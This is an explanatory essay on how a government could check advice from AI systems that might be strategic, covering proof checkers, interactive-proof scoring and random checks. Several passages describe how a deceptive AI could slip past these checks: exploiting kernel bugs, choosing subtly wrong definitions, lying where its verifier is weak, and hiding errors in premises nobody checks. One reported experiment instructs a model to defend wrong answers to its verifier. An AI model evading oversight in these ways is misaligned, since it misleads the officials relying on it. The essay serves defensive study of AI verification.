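Nobody can measure directly how often a judge of such debates is right. In the experiments above, the researchers knew the answers and could count the judge's mistakes. The government could hold practice debates about questions whose answers will be known within a few months, but it would have to assume that the results extend to a question about the next twenty years. Baig and colleagues' results suggest that AI judges, at least, would struggle with such a question.

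The staff can still check part of the dispute by asking each model for short-term predictions. For example, the model that warns the gene drive may spread might predict that at least one in 50 mosquitoes caught in the delta will be a hybrid, while the other predicts fewer than one in 1,000. Testing 500 mosquitoes would distinguish these predictions quite well, because the first implies about ten or more hybrids and the second probably none. The result would not settle the forecast for 2045, but it would give the minister a reason to trust one model's account of the risk more than the other's. If the models can't name any observation they would predict differently, the minister should be wary of choosing between them based on the debate.

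## Advice that can be broken into checkable parts

Catching mosquitoes in the delta would test only one premise of the advice. A mathematical proof can be tested completely, because it consists of small steps that a computer can check one by one. Mathematicians can therefore accept a proof from an AI system without knowing the system's record or motives. They did so several times in 2026, when AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. The government can similarly check parts of a recommendation to release mosquitoes, although it can't prove the whole recommendation correct.

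### What a proof checker does

People or AI systems usually write these proofs in Lean, a language for expressing definitions, theorems and proofs as computer code. When somebody compiles the code, a core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms or earlier steps. As *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains, a proof that passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, and nobody has to read it. *ProofVMM* (2026), a scheme for auditing Lean proofs, cites a joint statement on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November. At 50 lines a page, the proof's 17 million lines would fill 340,000 pages.

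Every check described so far lets some bad advice through, and lets more through when the advisor is trying to pass. But if a proof checker's kernel works and the axioms don't contradict each other, a false statement has no proof for the checker to accept, however deceptive the prover is. An AI that had written 300 bad proofs in a row could still be trusted on the next one if the checker accepted it.

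### What people still have to trust

The kernel is a program and can have bugs. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). It didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The disproof relied on a different bug, and the developers say they released a fix one hour after receiving the report (quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*).

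The second bug could make the kernel accept any false theorem, even when people used comparator. An independently written checker called nanoda didn't have this bug. But according to the notes from Lean, a single proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. An honest mistake is very unlikely to fit two different bugs, but a strategic prover can look for both. Using more checkers makes it harder to exploit a bug in every one. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) reports that six kernels have accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

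A prover could also cheat by adding the theorem itself as an axiom. This is easy to detect, because Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem relies on. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* (2026), a particle physics paper, reports only Lean's three standard axioms for its main results, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses the same three. Mathematicians routinely accept these axioms, which allow a proof to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and treat objects as equal once it has grouped them as equivalent.

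Someone also has to run the check. Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem and asked a mathematician to look at them. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician describes isolating the code first, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. The check then ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

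### Whether the theorem answers the question

The hardest part is making sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Xena gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice that mistake, since nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because Lean would accept a correct proof of it. For example, the theorem would still be true if someone limited it to cases where a = b, but it would be far easier to prove.

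In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of new results, described in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 290 of them came with Lean code, but for about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but someone who heard only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume the code proved the main result.

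Sometimes the statement itself is too long to check easily. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and the mathematician writing for Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the system proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably have made it false. This is good evidence against accidental errors, but an AI acting strategically could choose wrong definitions that made the theorem provable.

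Checking the parts can take a lot of expertise, as it did for OpenAI's proof that a quantum version of Yang–Mills theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, reviewed the proof. Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the written version was 1,147 pages long. The committee planned to release the formal version, written in Lean, first. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

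The formal theorem that OpenAI offered to test its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Early in November, Douglas and colleagues had said they were comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, which no proof checker can do. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work its construction builds on.

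A Lean check also doesn't cover the explanation written for human readers. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to translate the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors and produced a valid proof, so checking the Lean proof couldn't show whether the original argument was correct.

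Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down. In one case, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result needs five. They accept that the theorem is correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but anyone who takes an intermediate result from it can't rely on the Lean check for that result. A minister who read a verified report on gene drives would have the same problem with any figure that appeared only in the text.

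### Questioning an advisor until there is enough evidence

Few of the questions governments face can be stated in Lean. Computer scientists also study interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions and checks the answers. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc adapt the method for a human verifier, who sometimes makes mistakes.

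The claim stays fixed throughout the review. In each round, the verifier asks for a detail, the advisor supplies it, and the verifier runs a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes when the verifier does the check properly, and c the lowest probability that the verifier does it properly. In the worst case, a false claim always passes a check that the verifier gets wrong. The chance that it passes is then at most

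q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The verifier keeps a running score that starts at 1. Every pass divides the score by q̄, and a single failure ends the review with a rejection. The verifier accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. If δ is 5%, the score has to reach 20. If the verifier runs out of time before that, it rejects the claim.

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. One is that the probability of accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever strategy the advisor uses. A false claim passes each round with probability at most q̄. If it passes, the score rises from M to M/q̄, and otherwise it falls to 0. The average score after the round is therefore at most q̄ × M/q̄ = M. Since the score starts at 1, its average can never rise above 1. At most 5% of reviews of a false claim can therefore reach a score of 20, because otherwise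 the average would exceed 1.

The other guarantee is that if an honest advisor gives an adequate answer with probability at least a in each round, the verifier accepts a true claim with probability at least (a × c)ⁿ, where n is the number of rounds needed to reach the threshold. The full version allows a and c to vary between rounds. This guarantee needs an honest advisor because a dishonest one can get a true claim rejected by answering badly.

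The limit on false acceptance holds even for a strategic advisor because q comes from the structure of the task. Nobody has to estimate it from planted errors, which might differ from real ones. If a review accepts true claims at least 90% of the time and false ones at most 5% of the time, a true claim is at least 18 times as likely to pass as a false one. A pass would raise the government's confidence in the claim from 80% to about 99%.

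Human mistakes affect both guarantees. The table assumes that a properly done check exposes a false claim half the time, that the advisor always answers adequately, and that δ is 5%:

| Checks done properly | Rounds needed | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 3.1% | 100% |
| 99% | 5 | 3.3% | 95% |
| 95% | 5 | 4.0% | 77% |
| 90% | 6 | 2.8% | 53% |
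| 80% | 6 | 4.7% | 26% |

A careless verifier can make up for missed errors with an extra round, but every round is another chance to wrongly reject a true claim. The guarantee also covers only one claim. If a strategic advisor can submit 20 different false claims, each with an independent 5% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one is accepted is 64%. The government should therefore count how many versions of a recommendation it has reviewed.

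### A matrix product and a timetable

Suppose an AI multiplies two 20-by-20 tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the answer is C. Repeating the multiplication would take 15,600 arithmetic steps. A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 is much shorter. The verifier picks a random list t of 20 zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and compares the outcome with C times t. If C is right, the two always match.

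If C is wrong, the table AB − C has at least one nonzero entry. Suppose one is in the seventh column. Whatever the other 19 digits of t are, changing the seventh from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two results, so they can't match both times. At least half of all possible lists therefore expose the error. A wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3%, of passing five tests with fresh random lists, and the five tests take 11,700 steps in total.

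Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods under a model of human error, aiming to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones:

| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random tests | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the random tests meet both targets, and only if there are exactly five. Four tests would accept up to 6.5% of false claims, and six could accept fewer than 90% of true ones. But the error rates are assumptions, and nobody has tried the procedure with real people. If the full multiplication were half as mentally demanding as assumed, it would meet both targets too.

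Random checks work much less well on a conference timetable. Suppose an AI claims that its timetable meets 20 requirements, such as not putting a speaker in two rooms at once, but it breaks one of them. A verifier who checks one requirement at random has a 1/20 chance of finding the problem. If the verifier can draw the same requirement more than once, the chance of missing the problem after n draws is (19/20)ⁿ, so it takes 59 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it. Checking all 20 requirements once takes less work and is certain to find the problem if the verifier makes no mistakes. With 100 requirements and a verifier who does 90% of checks properly, it would take 332 random draws to have the same 95% chance.

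Each matrix test combines all the entries, so even a single error affects at least half of the possible tests, whereas an error in the timetable affects only one requirement in 20. A report on the mosquito release is more like the timetable, so the staff should check every important claim, as they should every citation, and use random checks mainly where one test can combine many figures. For example, they could compare the advisor's total for malaria deaths across 40 districts with the national register. This would expose most accidental errors, but a strategic advisor could make two errors that cancel out. Freivalds's test avoids this because the prover doesn't know in advance which entries the verifier will combine.

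The verifier can also mix random checks with questions prompted by the advisor's answers. Zhang and colleagues show that the guarantee still holds if every round has a fixed chance of being a random check, though the follow-up questions don't count towards acceptance because their chance of finding an error is unknown. If only one round in five is random, the timetable with 100 requirements needs 1,663 passes, five times as many as before, although the follow-up questions may find an error sooner.

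### AI verifiers on hard exam questions

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* also reports simulations in which a second AI model took the place of the human verifier. One model answered a multiple-choice question and defended its answer, while the other could accept, reject or ask for more support. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder still. The table shows how often the verifier accepted the advisor's first answer without the advisor changing it. The last column is calculated from the published counts:

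| Questions | Advisor and verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | 54% | 4% | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 15% | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | 57% | 3 of 8 | too few wrong answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73% | 37% | 2.0 |
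| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 25% | 32% | 0.8 |

The ratio of 12 is uncertain because the verifier accepted only two wrong answers. The results for Sonnet and Haiku are more worrying. Haiku's acceptance was fairly good evidence that an answer was right on GPQA Diamond, but on the harder exam Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as often as right ones. A government that tested this pair on questions with known answers and then used it on harder ones would have trusted it far too much.

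In another test on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet the right answer but instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of the wrong answers. When the researchers also told Sonnet that its verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15% for Sonnet's honest mistakes, probably because those mistakes were on questions that Haiku also found hard. A strategic advisor that could choose which questions to lie about would choose the ones its verifier finds hard.

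None of these results tests the guarantees, because the AI verifiers could ask any question and no check had a known chance of exposing a wrong answer.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

Breaking an argument into steps also lets a different person judge each step. Zhang and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

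Even good judges would produce some of this unreliability. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, each judge is right 90% of the time, and one objection is enough to reject the argument. A sound argument would pass only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), and an argument with one bad step would pass 1.4% of the time. A pass is good evidence that an argument is sound, with a likelihood ratio of 9, but the government would reject nearly nine in ten sound arguments. With three independent judges for each step and a majority vote, 57% of sound arguments would pass and the ratio would rise to 35. This requires 60 judgements, and it helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes.

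More judges won't help if each step looks right on its own but the steps don't fit together. Suppose the first step of the mosquito report is that the mosquitoes fly at most two kilometres, based on a study of a single night. The second is that the nearest related species lives five kilometres away, and the third is that the two will therefore never meet. A judge who sees only the first step will find that it matches the study, and one who sees only the third will find that it follows from the distances given. Neither will notice that the mosquitoes have more than one night to make the journey, so at least one person should read the whole argument.

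### The parts of one recommendation

The advice to release the mosquitoes this year depends on several kinds of premise. The confidence figures here are invented, and show what the government might believe after checking whatever it can:

| Premise | Kind | How to check it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria kills 4,000 people a year in the affected districts | Fact | Compare with death registers | 99% |
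| On the stated assumptions, the risk of spread to another species is 10% | Calculation | Repeat it with separate software | 98% |
| Fewer than one in 1,000 mosquitoes caught in the delta this year will be hybrids | Near-term prediction | Catch and test several thousand | 95% |
| The release will halve malaria deaths for 20 years | Causal claim | Partly, with the island trial | 70% |
| Preventing those deaths is worth a 10% risk of permanently altering another species | Value judgement | No test; the minister must decide | – |

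Checking the calculation doesn't show that its assumptions are true. If the advisor supplied a Lean proof, the theorem would have the form "if these assumptions hold, the risk is 10%". The proof would still be useful because it would force the advisor to state every assumption it used. *Lean-Verified No-Go Theorems for R-Symmetries and Modular Symmetries in 4D GUTs* describes this benefit for physics. An ecologist could then judge which of the assumptions are true of real mosquitoes.

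The value judgement has no confidence figure because no observation would show that it was right. Once the minister has accepted it, the case for the release holds only if the other four premises are all true. They can't all be true more often than any one of them is, so

P(all the premises are true) ≤ the lowest probability of any single premise

Here the probability that all four premises are true cannot exceed 70%, even if the first three are certain. If the premises are independent, it is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.70, or about 65%. If the government doesn't know how they are related, it can still put the probability between 62% and 70%, where the lower figure assumes that no two premises are ever false together. The staff would gain more from modestly strengthening the causal claim than from any further work on the death registers.

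The island trial could provide that improvement. Suppose it has a 90% chance of succeeding if the causal claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. A success would raise confidence in the claim from 70% to 88%, which is still below the roughly 95% the government needs.

The limit applies only to premises that the decision needs. If a one-tenth fall in deaths would be enough to justify the release, the government doesn't have to believe that deaths will halve, and an ecologist might be far more confident of the smaller effect. Asking how wrong each premise could be without changing the recommendation may therefore be as useful as checking the premise.

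### Errors placed beyond the checks

An honest advisor will make some of its mistakes in premises that the staff can check, but a strategic advisor can get every fact, calculation and short-term prediction right and exaggerate only how long the mosquitoes will keep malaria down. It could add another hundred accurate facts to make the report look more reliable, and the staff would still find no error.

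The government can make this harder by not letting the advisor decide what gets checked. In the timetable example, Zhang and colleagues have the organiser write the list of requirements before questioning the AI, so the AI's answers can't change the list. An ecologist could similarly list what a safe release depends on before reading the advisor's report. That list should include premises the advisor may have left out, such as the claim that releasing the mosquitoes now is better than waiting for the island trial.

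A good list shows the staff where the advice could be wrong, but they can't use it to test a claim about the next 20 years. For that claim, they would have to rely on evidence that the advisor didn't supply, such as the results of earlier mosquito-control programmes, or change the plan so that less depends on it. For example, the government could release mosquitoes whose gene drive dies out after a few generations, which would give it a chance to stop if malaria did not fall.
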